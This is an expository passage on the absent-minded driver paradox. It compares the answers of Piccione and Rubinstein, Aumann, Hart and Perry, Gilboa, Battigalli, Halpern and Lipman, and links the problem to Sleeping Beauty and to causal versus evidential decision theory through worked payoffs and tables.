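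The same reasoning explains why the driver, when he is at an intersection, would refuse an offer of 4/3 to give up his trip, although he would have considered it fair in the bar. Under his plan, the rest of the trip is still worth 4/3 if he is at the first intersection, but it is worth 2 if he is at the second. He should refuse because he might be at the second, and he could have decided to do so before he left.

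### Bad rules that also pass

A rule can be action-optimal without being the best plan. Suppose that the driver gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for passing both. In the bar, continuing with probability p is worth

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p².

The slope is 4p − 1. The best plan is to always continue, which is worth 2, and it is action-optimal, as the theorem requires. But always exiting is action-optimal too. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection, where exiting gives him 1. If he continued, he would exit at the second intersection and get 0. To do better, he would have to continue at both intersections, but he can change only his action at the current one.

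Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the test, even though it is worth 7/8 in the bar, less than any other rule. The test checks whether the slope of the payoff is zero, and the slope can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

This failure can also occur without absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point with the example of a person who has to choose a password and later repeat it. If he always uses the worse of two passwords, switching on just one occasion produces a mismatch, so he has no reason to switch.

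Aumann and colleagues have an example of their own with three intersections, which dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, uses to criticise them. The driver gets 7, 0 or 22 for exiting at the first, second or third intersection, and 2 for passing all three. His expected payoff in the bar is

7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³,

and its slope is −7 + 44p − 60p², which is zero at p = 7/30 and at p = 1/2. Both of these rules are action-optimal, and so is always exiting, because the slope is negative at p = 0. Always continuing is not, because a driver who always continues would rather exit where he is.

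| Action-optimal rule (p) | Payoff expected in the bar | Payoff expected at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The driver's best plan is to always exit, which gives him a payoff of 7 at the first intersection. But once he is on the road, continuing half the time appears to be worth 50/7, or about 7.14, which seems to give him a reason to switch.

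### Choosing among the rules that pass

Aumann and colleagues answer with their assumption that when a game has several equilibria, no player can select one by his own action, so something outside the game, such as custom, has to settle which one the players follow. The driver can coordinate his choices only in the bar, where he should choose always to exit. If he mistakenly chose there to exit with probability 1/2, he should stick to that choice on the road, because he gains nothing by deviating at one intersection if he expects to follow it at the others.

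dadadarren finds this unconvincing. Even separate people playing a coordination game might well settle on the equilibrium that pays them all most, and here that seems to be the rule worth 50/7. To say that absentmindedness prevents the driver from doing this looks ad hoc. The objection continues that if the planning-optimal rule always passes the test, and the driver must always follow it whatever its payoff at the intersection, then the calculation at the intersection plays no part in his decision.

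The figure 50/7 is an average over arrivals at intersections, not over trips, which answers most of the first complaint. Suppose the driver makes 400 trips, continuing half the time. On average, he exits at the first intersection on 200 of them, at the second on 100 and at the third on 50, and he passes all three on 50. His total payoff is 1,400 + 0 + 1,100 + 100 = 2,600, or 6.5 a trip. But he arrives at an intersection 700 times, and a trip that pays 22 includes three of those arrivals, while a trip that pays 7 includes only one. Counting each trip's payoff once per arrival gives a total of 5,000, and 5,000/700 is 50/7. A driver who aimed for the higher average would earn less per trip. The commenter JBlack makes the point that the action payoff is averaged over decision points in the discussion of dadadarren's post.

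Each rule weights the routes differently, so the action payoff is a poor guide to which of two rules is better. It is still a sound guide to whether the driver should exit or continue here, given what he does elsewhere, because both choices are evaluated with the same weights.

The complaint that action-optimality is redundant is harder to dismiss, but how much it matters depends on what the test is for. The test doesn't help the driver find the best rule, since the calculation in the bar already does that, and it can lead to the worst rule available. But it can still answer the charge that the driver would have reason to abandon the best plan once on the road. That only requires showing that the plan survives reconsideration, and it always does if the driver can decide by tossing a coin.

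The claim that the driver can coordinate only in the bar may also be too strong. JBlack argues that a driver who never made a plan, or has forgotten it, could work out at any intersection which rule would have been best before the trip. He would get the same answer at every intersection, so he would in effect have coordinated on the road. This fails only when several rules tie for best. If exiting at the first intersection and passing both were each worth 1, and exiting at the second were worth 0, then always exiting and always continuing would be equally good plans. The driver would have to remember which he had picked, or risk continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second.

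### The driver without a coin

The answer does not work for the original driver if he cannot randomise. If his rule is to always continue, he should exit at the current intersection, and if his rule is to always exit, he should continue, so neither rule is action-optimal. Schwarz calls this an unstable decision problem.

Aumann, Hart and Perry thought this case "not particularly interesting" and supposed that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein disagree and say that the paradox appears there "in full strength".

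The theorem helps explain what goes wrong. Always continuing is the better of the two fixed rules, but a driver with a coin can do better. At q = 1 the planning slope is 4 − 6 = −2, so even in the bar the driver would gain by planning to continue slightly less often. His wish to exit once he is on the road reflects this gain, but without a coin he can only switch to always exiting, which lowers his payoff from 1 to 0. When a fixed rule is best even among rules that use a coin, as with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the theorem still applies and a driver without a coin does not face this problem.

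This explains why the driver is tempted, but not why he should resist. A driver who cannot randomise still finds that his best plan looks wrong to him, even if he considers changing only his present action, as Aumann and colleagues say he should. Their claim that there is no inconsistency therefore holds only for a driver who can randomise. How serious this limitation is depends on how easily he could find something to use as a coin.

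### Is a one-off deviation believable?

Piccione and Rubinstein also question the approach in cases where it does work. Aumann and colleagues had called the idea that the driver could control his later behaviour a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what mysterious process would lead him to believe that changing his action now is a one-off event, and no evidence about what he will do later, even though he knows he will face identical circumstances. If he finds a good reason to exit here, he should expect to find it equally good at the next intersection.

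Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that because the same reasoning holds at both intersections, the driver must end up following the same rule at both, but this requirement does not apply to every alternative he considers. To test the rule, he imagines departing from it at one intersection while following it at the other. If he finds no reason to depart, he never does, so the question of what a departure would reveal about his later behaviour does not arise. Game theorists test equilibria between separate players in the same way, by changing one player's action and holding the others fixed.

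That reply explains how the test works but doesn't show that it is the right test. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper describes the opposite assumption, that the driver has a single self who expects to do at any later intersection whatever he decides now. On that assumption, only the 4/9 rule is stable. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions somewhat intuitive and think neither is valid in every case. They also note that the modified multiself approach needs an additional assumption when the player is forgetful. With perfect recall, a player's beliefs at each point don't depend on her earlier selves' choices, and she can work out the best decisions of her later selves one by one. The driver's beliefs do depend on how he behaved earlier, so the approach has to assume that he may treat that behaviour as settled while he deliberates.

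The first premise is hard to deny as a claim about cause and effect on an ordinary road, because a resolution that the driver forgets within minutes cannot control what he does next. Aumann, Hart and Perry grant that one can imagine situations in which their premises fail, but they say that Piccione and Rubinstein have yet to produce "an explicit scenario that does display a paradox". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that nobody could produce an explicit barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves, either. They say they do have a scenario if it only has to specify how the driver reasons. Their version with the computer program also gives him the control that he otherwise lacks.

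That extra control also changes which plan is best. Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and typing N would replace it with a program that continues with probability 1/3 without asking him again. In the bar, the driver considers typing N with probability a whenever the program asks. At the first intersection, N is worth 1. Typing Y takes him to the second intersection two times in three, where N is worth 3 and Y is worth 2. His expected payoff is

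a + (2/3)(1 − a)(2 + a) = 4/3 + a/3 − 2a²/3,

which is highest at a = 1/4, where it equals 11/8. This is slightly more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. A replaced program stays replaced after he has forgotten about it, so it serves as a crude form of memory, like a mark on the dashboard. A driver with this option should plan from the start to type N one time in four, and his reluctance always to type Y at an intersection agrees with that plan.

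## What other answers have been given, and what does each assume?

In 1997 *Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper with a set of replies. Besides Aumann, Hart and Perry, the contributors included Itzhak Gilboa, Battigalli, Halpern (1997, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*) and Lipman (1997, *More Absentmindedness*). Most of them concluded that the driver should exit with probability 1/3, as he planned in the bar, but they started from different assumptions.

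Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by whether the driver has a planning stage before the trip and whether, at an intersection, he can control what he will do at later ones. In their own version of the paradox, he plans in the bar, then reviews the plan on the road as if a new rule would also bind him at later intersections.

| Who | Does the driver plan before the trip? | What can he change at an intersection? | Exit probability that passes |
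|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein (original test) | Yes | This action and all later ones | 5/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This action only | 1/3 |
| Gilboa | No | This action only | 1/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This action, and actions at points the plan would never reach | 1/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | This action and all later ones, but only on the first visit | 1/3 |

The driver wants to exit more often than he planned because he thinks he may already be at the second intersection and assumes that a change made at the first would carry over to the second. If either belief is removed, he has no reason to change his plan. Halpern removes the first, while Gilboa, Battigalli, and Aumann, Hart and Perry remove the second.

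### Two agents instead of one driver

Gilboa blames the way the problem is set up. He argues that decision problems can and should be formulated so that no information set contains two decision points on the same path. In his view, a tree that breaks this rule violates basic but often unstated foundations of decision theory.

He therefore replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Each is equally likely to act at the first intersection, and an agent who has to act does not know whether he is first or second. Neither agent can control the other, and they cannot plan together beforehand.

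Each agent now has his own information set. It still contains two points, but they lie on different branches of the tree. Chance has put him first at one point and second at the other, where the first agent has already continued. No path crosses the same set twice, so neither agent is absentminded and Bayes' rule applies as usual.

Suppose one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q. Averaging over who goes first, their expected payoff is

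½p(4 − 3q) + ½q(4 − 3p) = 2p + 2q − 3pq.

As p rises, this changes at the rate 2 − 3q. The first agent should therefore continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if q is above 2/3. He is indifferent if q equals 2/3. The same holds for the other agent with p and q exchanged. In the only equilibrium where both follow the same rule, each exits with probability 1/3, and their expected payoff is 4/3.

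Lipman observes that Gilboa and Aumann, Hart and Perry are making essentially the same argument. As Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, explain, the two sides end up doing the same calculation. An agent gets a turn with probability (1 + q)/2, and if he gets none, the other agent has exited at the first intersection for a payoff of 0. Dividing the expected payoff above by (1 + q)/2 gives the payoff he expects when he has to act,

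[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q),

which is exactly what the driver calculates at an intersection when he tests whether his rule is action-optimal.

Lipman also thinks that Gilboa's version clearly resolves Grove and Halpern's puzzle about why the trip seems to be worth more on the road than in the bar. The arithmetic supports this. When both agents follow the 2/3 rule, each has a 1/6 chance of never getting a turn, because the other may go first and exit. An agent who gets a turn can rule that out, so his expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 8/5. The two values are consistent, because a 5/6 chance of 8/5, and otherwise nothing, is worth 4/3. The original driver learns nothing by reaching an intersection, since he was certain to reach one, so the explanation depends on accepting the two agents as a fair description of him.

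### The equilibrium no driver can reach

Gilboa's game has other equilibria, in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. Each strategy is the best response to the other. If the agent who continues goes first, they get home, and if he goes second, they end up in the disastrous area. Their expected payoff is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, which is higher than the absentminded driver's maximum of 4/3.

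The two agents can do this because each keeps his identity wherever he is on the road. The driver would need something equivalent. Suppose a coin toss decided which intersection had a red sign and which a blue one. He could then plan to continue at red and exit at blue, and would earn 2 on average without remembering anything. But the colours would divide his information set in two, whereas in the original problem he cannot tell the intersections apart.

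Piccione and Rubinstein raise this equilibrium as an objection because it means that an agent may believe his twin behaves differently from him. Accepting only equilibria in which both agents follow the same rule would exclude it, but that is an added requirement. Aumann, Hart and Perry derive this requirement from their premise that the same reasoning must hold at both intersections.

The equal chance of going first matters too. If one agent went first 60% of the time, then in the equilibrium where both randomise, he would continue with probability 8/15 and the other with probability 4/5, neither of which is the driver's best plan. The chance of one half represents the two agents really being the same person, and nothing on the road corresponds to it.

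Piccione and Rubinstein object most strongly to Gilboa's claim that his formulation is the correct one. Most game theorists think of a game as a physical description of a situation, and some think of it as a description of how the players perceive it. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that Gilboa's game is neither. The car has only one driver, and they find it hard to believe that anyone would think of himself as two selves who are equally likely to act first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. They add that treating these selves as separate agents rules out by definition what they wanted to examine, a driver who controls what he does at a future intersection.

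This is a good reply to the claim that everyone must describe the problem as Gilboa does. It is a weaker objection to using the game for calculation. The game also has the practical advantage that two people can play it, so Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, could test it without making anyone forget.

### Revising only where the plan does not lead

Battigalli's assumption falls between letting a player control only her present action and letting her control everything that follows. A player who reconsiders can change her present action, on this occasion only, and her actions at any information set that her original plan would never have reached. He calls a plan constrained time consistent if no such revision improves on it.

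His reason is that a player who remembers her plan and sees no sign of having departed from it will assume that she has followed it. Battigalli considers this assumption part of what it means to have a plan. At any point the old plan leads to, she will therefore continue with it, even if she has since decided to change it. If she reaches a point the old plan never leads to, she can infer from being there that she has changed course.

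This removes the temptation in his example of the woman with a prize of 2. She plans to gamble only after tails and then choose right, but after seeing heads she would like to gamble and choose left. By the time she chooses, however, she will have forgotten the toss and will know only that she is gambling. Her plan tells her to gamble only after tails, so she will choose right and lose the prize. The same would happen if a partner made the second choice, because the partner would take the gamble as a sign of tails.

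The driver has only one information set, and he reaches it whatever his plan, so he has no unreachable points at which to revise his behaviour. Battigalli's test is therefore the same as action-optimality here, and only the rule of exiting with probability 1/3 passes it.

Battigalli proves that every optimal plan passes his test in any decision problem, but some inferior plans pass too. In the example with the prize, the woman could plan to gamble after heads, keep the prize after tails, and choose left if she gambles. This plan gives her (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 on average instead of 4, but once she has adopted it, she has no reason to change any single action.

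Battigalli's test is nevertheless stricter than action-optimality in some problems. Suppose a player can stop at once for a safe payoff or go on in one of two ways, after which she forgets which way she chose and must choose again. One combination of choices gives a higher payoff than stopping. If she plans to stop, she may still hesitate to go on, because her later self will not know which way she went and might play safe. Stopping can therefore be action-optimal. Battigalli lets her expect that her later self, finding that she did not stop, will conclude that she switched to the better plan. He admits that this expectation is more plausible for one person than for two partners, and that it depends on the payoffs.

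### Orders that can travel when information cannot

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that Battigalli's approach suits a team whose members have trouble communicating, but they point out that a person who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the artillery commander but still able to tell the commander whether to open fire. Similarly, someone may read a report that is too detailed to memorise but remember what she concluded from it.

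The example counts against the claim that a change of mind can never carry over to a later self. If the same held for the woman with the prize, she would forget the toss but remember the word "left" or "right". She would then win 5 after heads and 6 after tails, an average of 5.5.

Battigalli had partly anticipated this. He wrote that if a player can influence her later beliefs, the model should include this possibility explicitly, which would make it a different decision problem. In that problem, the woman would plan from the beginning to remember the word and would have no reason to depart from her plan after seeing the toss. The battlefield example therefore does not refute Battigalli's analysis of the original tree, but it undermines the assumption that an information set fully determines what a forgetful person can carry forward. This is the point Piccione and Rubinstein most want to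 make.

### Reconsidering only on the first visit

Halpern leaves the driver in control of his later behaviour but restricts when he may use that control. Under what Halpern calls gt-consistency, a player who reviews his strategy at an information set believes that he is there for the first time. The driver is therefore certain that he is at the first intersection, the only belief under which he still wants to continue with probability 2/3. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern identifies a class of problems, including the driver's, in which the optimal plans are the gt-consistent ones.

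The result is unsurprising, because a driver who knows that he is at the first intersection still has the whole trip ahead of him and has to choose one rule for both intersections. He therefore faces the same choice among rules as he did in the bar. If he could change only his present action, he should continue for certain, which would be worth 2 if he followed the 2/3 rule at the second intersection. Combining Halpern's assumption about belief with Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumption about control would therefore not yield the 1/3 answer.

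Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to make sense of. On one reading they suggest, the driver reasons that he would make any change at the first opportunity, so if he now wants to change his plan, he must be at the first intersection. But he should also draw conclusions when he doesn't want to change it. If he reviews his plan and finds nothing wrong with it, he has no reason to rule out having done the same at an earlier intersection.

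One could instead read the assumption as a fact about when the driver thinks. Perhaps he reviews his plan once, at the first intersection, and afterwards follows it without reflection. Then, whenever he is reviewing it, he would be right to believe that he is at the first intersection. But something in him must keep track of whether the review has taken place, and he is not supposed to have that kind of memory.

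### Knowing which rule one is following

The more lasting part of Halpern's paper concerns the driver's knowledge of his own strategy, a point Halpern and Pass restate in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (2022). If a player always knows what strategy he is using and can change it, he may be using different strategies at two points in the same information set. He then knows different things at those points, although the game tree represents them as indistinguishable.

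The driver's revision causes a problem whether or not he remembers making it. Suppose that at the first intersection he switches from exiting with probability 1/3 to exiting with probability 2/3. If he still knows this at the next intersection, he can infer that he has already passed one, because he left the bar with a different rule. He then knows where he is and should exit for certain. If he does not know that he has switched, it is unclear how the new rule could govern his action.

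Halpern proposed a richer model in which one can state explicitly what a player knows about the strategy in use, drawing on computer science research on reasoning about knowledge. Halpern and Pass later separated two ideas that coincide when players have perfect recall. In the first, a player commits to a strategy before the start and considers only strategies that respect the information sets, so the driver keeps the plan he made at the bar. In the second, a player may reconsider along the way, which Halpern and Pass analyse by constructing a different game in which switching strategies causes less trouble.

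### The case for more than one answer

Lipman thinks much of the debate went wrong by assuming that there is "one true way" to model how a person with imperfect recall perceives his situation. He also describes the reading in which the strategy the driver picks now will also govern any later action. That reading keeps both ingredients of the driver's temptation and leads to Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent rule, which is to exit with probability 5/9.

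Piccione and Rubinstein "fully agree" with Lipman's criticism. They see no justification for ruling out in advance that a driver might consider a change that lasts beyond the present intersection. They also cite Lipman and Ken Binmore's *A Note on Imperfect Recall* (1996) for arguments that a strategy other than the best advance plan can be reasonable.

Binmore holds that theorists cannot settle how to analyse such problems without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply). Such a model would describe step by step how the driver reaches a decision, and would have to specify what he stores, when he reconsiders, and whether a new conclusion overwrites the old one. Piccione and Rubinstein agree. Board returned to the problem and to action-optimality in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (2003), six years after the symposium.

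### A program that offers to replace itself

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example provides a small part of such a description. Their driver runs a computer program at each intersection and types Y to accept its rule or N to replace the program for good, so he really can control what he does later.

Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability q, and that the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. He is then at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q). Typing Y is worth

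(8q − 6q²)/(1 + q),

and replacing the program with one that continues with probability p is worth

[4p − 3p² + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q).

The second payoff minus the first simplifies to

(p − q)(4 − 6q − 3p)/(1 + q).

This is positive whenever p lies between q and (4 − 6q)/3, so the driver prefers any replacement in that range. If the program's answer is the best advance plan, q = 2/3, the range runs from 0 to 2/3. If its answer is a fair coin, q = 1/2, the range runs from 1/3 to 1/2. The range disappears only when q equals (4 − 6q)/3, at q = 4/9. The only program the driver never wants to replace is therefore the one that tells him to exit with probability 5/9.

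Piccione and Rubinstein's reply contains a slip here. It gives the rule that always passes as "continue" with probability 5/9, but their first paper derives "exit" with probability 5/9, and the reply itself uses "exit" when describing Lipman's reading. The formula confirms that "exit" is right, since a driver whose program continued with probability 5/9 would prefer any replacement that continues with a probability between 2/9 and 5/9.

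The result depends on the terms of the offer. If N replaced the program at one intersection only, the driver would be in the position that Aumann, Hart and Perry describe, and only the program that continues with probability 2/3 would pass. The same would be true if N were permanent but the driver received the offer only at the first intersection, as in Halpern's account, because he would then compare 4p − 3p² with 4q − 3q², as he did in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein present their version as further evidence that the standard model is ambiguous, not as proof that the driver should exit with probability 5/9.

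### Where the answers come apart

The agreement on exiting with probability 1/3 depends partly on the payoffs. For the earlier driver who gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second, and 2 for passing both, the best plan is to continue every time, but always exiting and continuing with probability 1/4 are also action-optimal.

Aumann, Hart and Perry rely on the planning stage to pick out the best of these. Gilboa's version has no planning stage. The agents' expected payoff is 1 − (p + q)/2 + 2pq. It is an equilibrium for both agents to always exit, which gives them 1, even though they would get 2 if both always continued. Nothing in the game directs them to the better equilibrium. Planning in advance therefore changes the answer here, although it made no difference in the original problem.

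Halpern's assumption selects only the best plan here, because a driver who believes he is at the first intersection compares complete rules as he would in the bar. The assumption that a new rule binds the driver from now on also selects only the best plan. Continuing from either intersection to the end of the highway gives him 2, the highest payoff available, so he would replace any other rule with that one. But this binding assumption selects an inferior rule in the original problem, and action-optimality accepts two inferior rules in this one, so neither test can reliably replace working out the best plan in advance.

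### What the authors agreed on

By the end of the exchange, Piccione and Rubinstein thought there was a consensus on the main claim of their original paper, that details which make no difference when a player has perfect recall can determine the answer when he does not. They mention in particular whether he remembers his strategy and what leads him to reassess it.

The symposium's contributors disagreed about what to do about this. Some thought the standard game tree was adequate if interpreted correctly, while others wanted to add to it, though only Halpern tried to do so. They also disagreed about whether there is a single correct interpretation. Aumann, Hart and Perry called the assumption that the driver can change his later behaviour incorrect, and Gilboa considered the original tree itself a mistake. Lipman thought several interpretations were legitimate, as did Piccione and Rubinstein.

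Nine years later, Deck and Sarangi still saw no clear theoretical consensus. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) assume that a player controls only his present action, because they consider action-optimality a fundamental principle of decision making. On that basis, they extend several standard equilibrium concepts to forgetful players. Halpern and Pass instead assume that a player chooses a whole strategy. The two approaches give the same results under perfect recall but can give different results without it.

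## What should the driver believe about where he is?

What the driver should do at an intersection depends partly on how likely he thinks he is to be at the first one. Aumann, Hart and Perry's defence of the best plan works only if he holds the frequency belief. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt that belief too, but they also find the Z-consistent belief reasonable and take no firm view on which is right.

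### Counting arrivals or counting trips

Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection. His trip ends in the disastrous area with probability 1/2, and at home or at the motel with probability 1/4 each. The Z-consistent belief divides each probability equally among the intersections on the route to that destination. The route to the disastrous area passes only the first intersection, so that intersection gets the full 1/2. The other two routes pass both intersections, so each adds 1/8 to the first and 1/8 to the second. The total for the first intersection is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4.

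If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the probability that he is at the first one is 1/(1 + p) under the frequency belief and 1 − p/2 under the Z-consistent belief. When p is 1/2, these are 2/3 and 3/4. The two beliefs agree only when p is 0 or 1.

The frequency belief describes the driver's arrivals over many trips. The argument for the Z-consistent belief is that the driver was certain to reach an intersection, so he learns nothing about his coin flips by reaching one and should keep the same probabilities for the routes.

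### A bet against the Z-consistent belief

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver with Z-consistent beliefs is open to "a sort of 'money pump.'" In their example, chance first sends the decision maker left or right with equal probability. The left path has one decision point, and the right path has two, the second reached only if he continues at the first. He can't tell the three points apart, and his rule is always to continue. The Z-consistent belief assigns probability 1/2 to the point on the left and 1/4 to each point on the right, whereas the frequency belief assigns 1/3 to each of the three.

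Whenever the driver reaches a decision point, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the left and loses $1 if he is on the right. With Z-consistent beliefs he expects to gain 5 cents, so he accepts. But he gets the offer twice if he is on the right, so half the time he wins $1.10 and half the time he loses $2, an average loss of 45 cents. With frequency beliefs he would expect to lose 30 cents on each bet and refuse.

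The Z-consistent belief can also make someone turn down a good bet. At each intersection he reaches, the passenger in *The Forgetful Passenger* can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. He gains $5 a trip on average if he buys every time. But with Z-consistent beliefs, he always thinks the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both, so he values the ticket at $25 and refuses it.

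Aumann and colleagues calculate that a fair ticket at an intersection costs $33.33. On average, a passenger who buys one at every intersection at that price spends $50 a trip and wins back $50. They take this to confirm that he should think he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3.

These examples count against the Z-consistent belief only if the bettor evaluates each bet separately. If he treated accepting one bet as accepting all of them, he would choose differently.

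### Grove and Halpern's puzzle

With frequency beliefs, the driver values his best plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 once he reaches an intersection. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, tried to explain this change. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Grove and Halpern assign a probability to each pair consisting of a complete route and an intersection on it, such as "going home, now at the second intersection". The payoff for a pair is what the driver gets at the end of the route.

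Adding up the pairs for each route gives these probabilities when p = 2/3:

| Where the trip ends | Payoff | Probability in the bar | At an intersection, frequency belief | At an intersection, Z-consistent belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Home | 4 | 2/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel | 1 | 4/9 | 8/15 | 4/9 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 8/5 | 4/3 |

The frequency belief gives extra weight to routes that pass two intersections, the only routes with a nonzero payoff. The Z-consistent belief gives every route its original weight, so the trip is worth 4/3 in both places. Grove and Halpern conclude that the expected value of a game is not well defined for an absentminded player in the middle of it.

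The Z-consistent belief avoids the jump in value, but it has a strange consequence. With p = 2/3, it gives the first intersection a total probability of 2/3, half from the route to the disastrous area and half from the two longer routes. So if a passer-by tells the driver that he is at the first intersection, he should think he is as likely to exit there as to continue, even though the coin he is about to toss favours continuing by two to one. With frequency beliefs, he would expect to continue with probability 2/3, which matches the coin.

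Schwarz accepts this consequence in his 2008 draft. He replaces the coin's probability p of continuing at the first intersection with p/(2 − p), and shows that the driver's expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. He concludes that the paradox arises only for people who hold the frequency belief. A driver who adopts the Z-consistent probabilities for his location but still uses p at the first intersection would value his plan at (2/3)(4/3) + (1/3)(2) = 14/9, so most of the jump in expected payoff would return.

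It is also doubtful that the jump needs correcting. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, with forgetting but no absentmindedness, in which the chance of reaching a prize is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2. Three equally likely routes can produce these numbers. One passes a red sign, another passes a blue sign, and the route to the prize passes both. The traveller recognises the colours but forgets any sign he has already passed. Each sign stands on two of the three routes, one of which leads to the prize, so seeing either sign raises his probability to 1/2.

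No route passes the same sign twice, so the frequency and Z-consistent beliefs are identical here, and both produce the jump in value. A preference for stable values is therefore a weak reason to adopt the Z-consistent belief. A change in value alone is also not a reason to change plans, as Rabinowicz argues in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have the same disagreement about the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

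"Halfers" say the probability of heads is 1/2, because Sleeping Beauty knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" say it is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein's betting example has the same structure, with left for heads and right for tails. Schwarz also finds this structure in the driver's own trip, where the first intersection corresponds to Monday, the second to Tuesday, and a toss that makes him exit to heads. The driver tosses his coin only after reaching the first intersection, but Schwarz follows the common view that this makes no difference.

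In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) therefore call the frequency belief "generalized thirding" and the Z-consistent belief "generalized double halving". "Double" refers to a disagreement among halfers about how probable Beauty should think heads is if she learns that it is Monday. Some say the probability should rise to 2/3, which corresponds to the driver's strange expectation about his coin. Double halfers say it should stay at 1/2.

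Double halfers avoid the strange expectation, but their probabilities don't combine in the usual way. If a double-halfer driver uses a fair coin, he thinks he is at the first intersection with probability 3/4, and that he would exit there with probability 1/2. Multiplying these gives a 3/8 probability of ending up in the disastrous area, but he also thinks that probability is 1/2. dadadarren calls this kind of mismatch the Achilles' heel of double halving.

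### Whether one choice is evidence about the other

Deciding to exit at this intersection does not cause the driver to exit at the other one. But since he reasons the same way at both, his decision is good evidence of what he does at the other. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should affect a choice. According to causal decision theory, a person should consider only what her action would cause. According to evidential decision theory, she should consider what she would expect to happen, given that she performs it.

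Tewolde and colleagues apply this distinction to information sets. A causal decision maker who considers a new action assumes she followed her old rule on earlier visits to the set and will follow it on later ones. An evidential decision maker assumes she takes the new action on every visit. The causal decision maker can therefore end up considering a sequence of actions that no single rule could produce, such as continuing for certain at one intersection and exiting for certain at the other.

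The distinction affects whether a decision maker accepts Piccione and Rubinstein's bet. An evidential decision maker with Z-consistent beliefs knows that if she accepts now, she also accepts at any other point she visits. She expects to win $1.10 with probability 1/2 and lose $2 with probability 1/2, so she refuses. But if she has frequency beliefs, she can lose money on a different bet, which loses $3 on the left and wins $1 at each point on the right. The table shows what each person expects to gain by accepting.

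| Belief and decision theory | Bet A: +$1.10 on the left, −$1 on the right | Bet B: −$3 on the left, +$1 on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, causal | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Frequency, evidential | −$0.97 | +$0.33 |
| Z-consistent, causal | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Z-consistent, evidential | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |
| Actual average per run if she always accepts | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |

Both bets lose money, and only two of the four people refuse both. A trip to the right involves two bets, and a bettor should account for the second one exactly once. She can do this by giving the right more probability, as the frequency belief does, or by counting both bets, as evidential reasoning does. Someone who does both counts the second bet twice, and someone who does neither leaves it out.

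In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the general strategy of testing beliefs this way. One builds a decision problem around Sleeping Beauty, works out which choice follows from each belief, and judges whether that choice is reasonable. But an unreasonable choice may result from the decision theory rather than the belief, so Piccione and Rubinstein's bet refutes the Z-consistent belief only for someone who already uses causal decision theory.

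Halfers have used this defence, but it doesn't protect them from every bet. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs a variant of the problem in which evidential decision theorists accept a losing set of bets whether they are halfers or thirders.

### What each combination recommends

The driver's choice of coin similarly depends on both his belief and his decision theory. Piccione and Rubinstein's original test adds a third possibility, in which he controls his present and later actions but treats his current location as settled. For each combination, the table gives the probability of continuing that he would have no reason to change, followed by the expected payoff of using that probability, as calculated in the bar.

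| What the driver takes his choice to affect | Frequency belief | Z-consistent belief |
|---|---|---|
| This intersection only | 2/3 (1.33) | About 0.74 (1.32) |
| Both intersections, with beliefs held fixed | 4/9 (1.19) | 1/2 (1.25) |
| Both intersections, with beliefs that move with the choice | About 0.53 (1.28) | 2/3 (1.33) |

In the top row, the driver reasons causally. The frequency belief makes this the test of action-optimality, which only 2/3 passes. With Z-consistent beliefs, suppose he continues with probability q at the other intersection. Continuing here instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3q if he is at the first intersection and costs him 3 if he is at the second, so his expected gain is

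(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3q/2 = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q².

This is zero at q ≈ 0.74. Below that he should continue for certain, and above it he should exit for certain.

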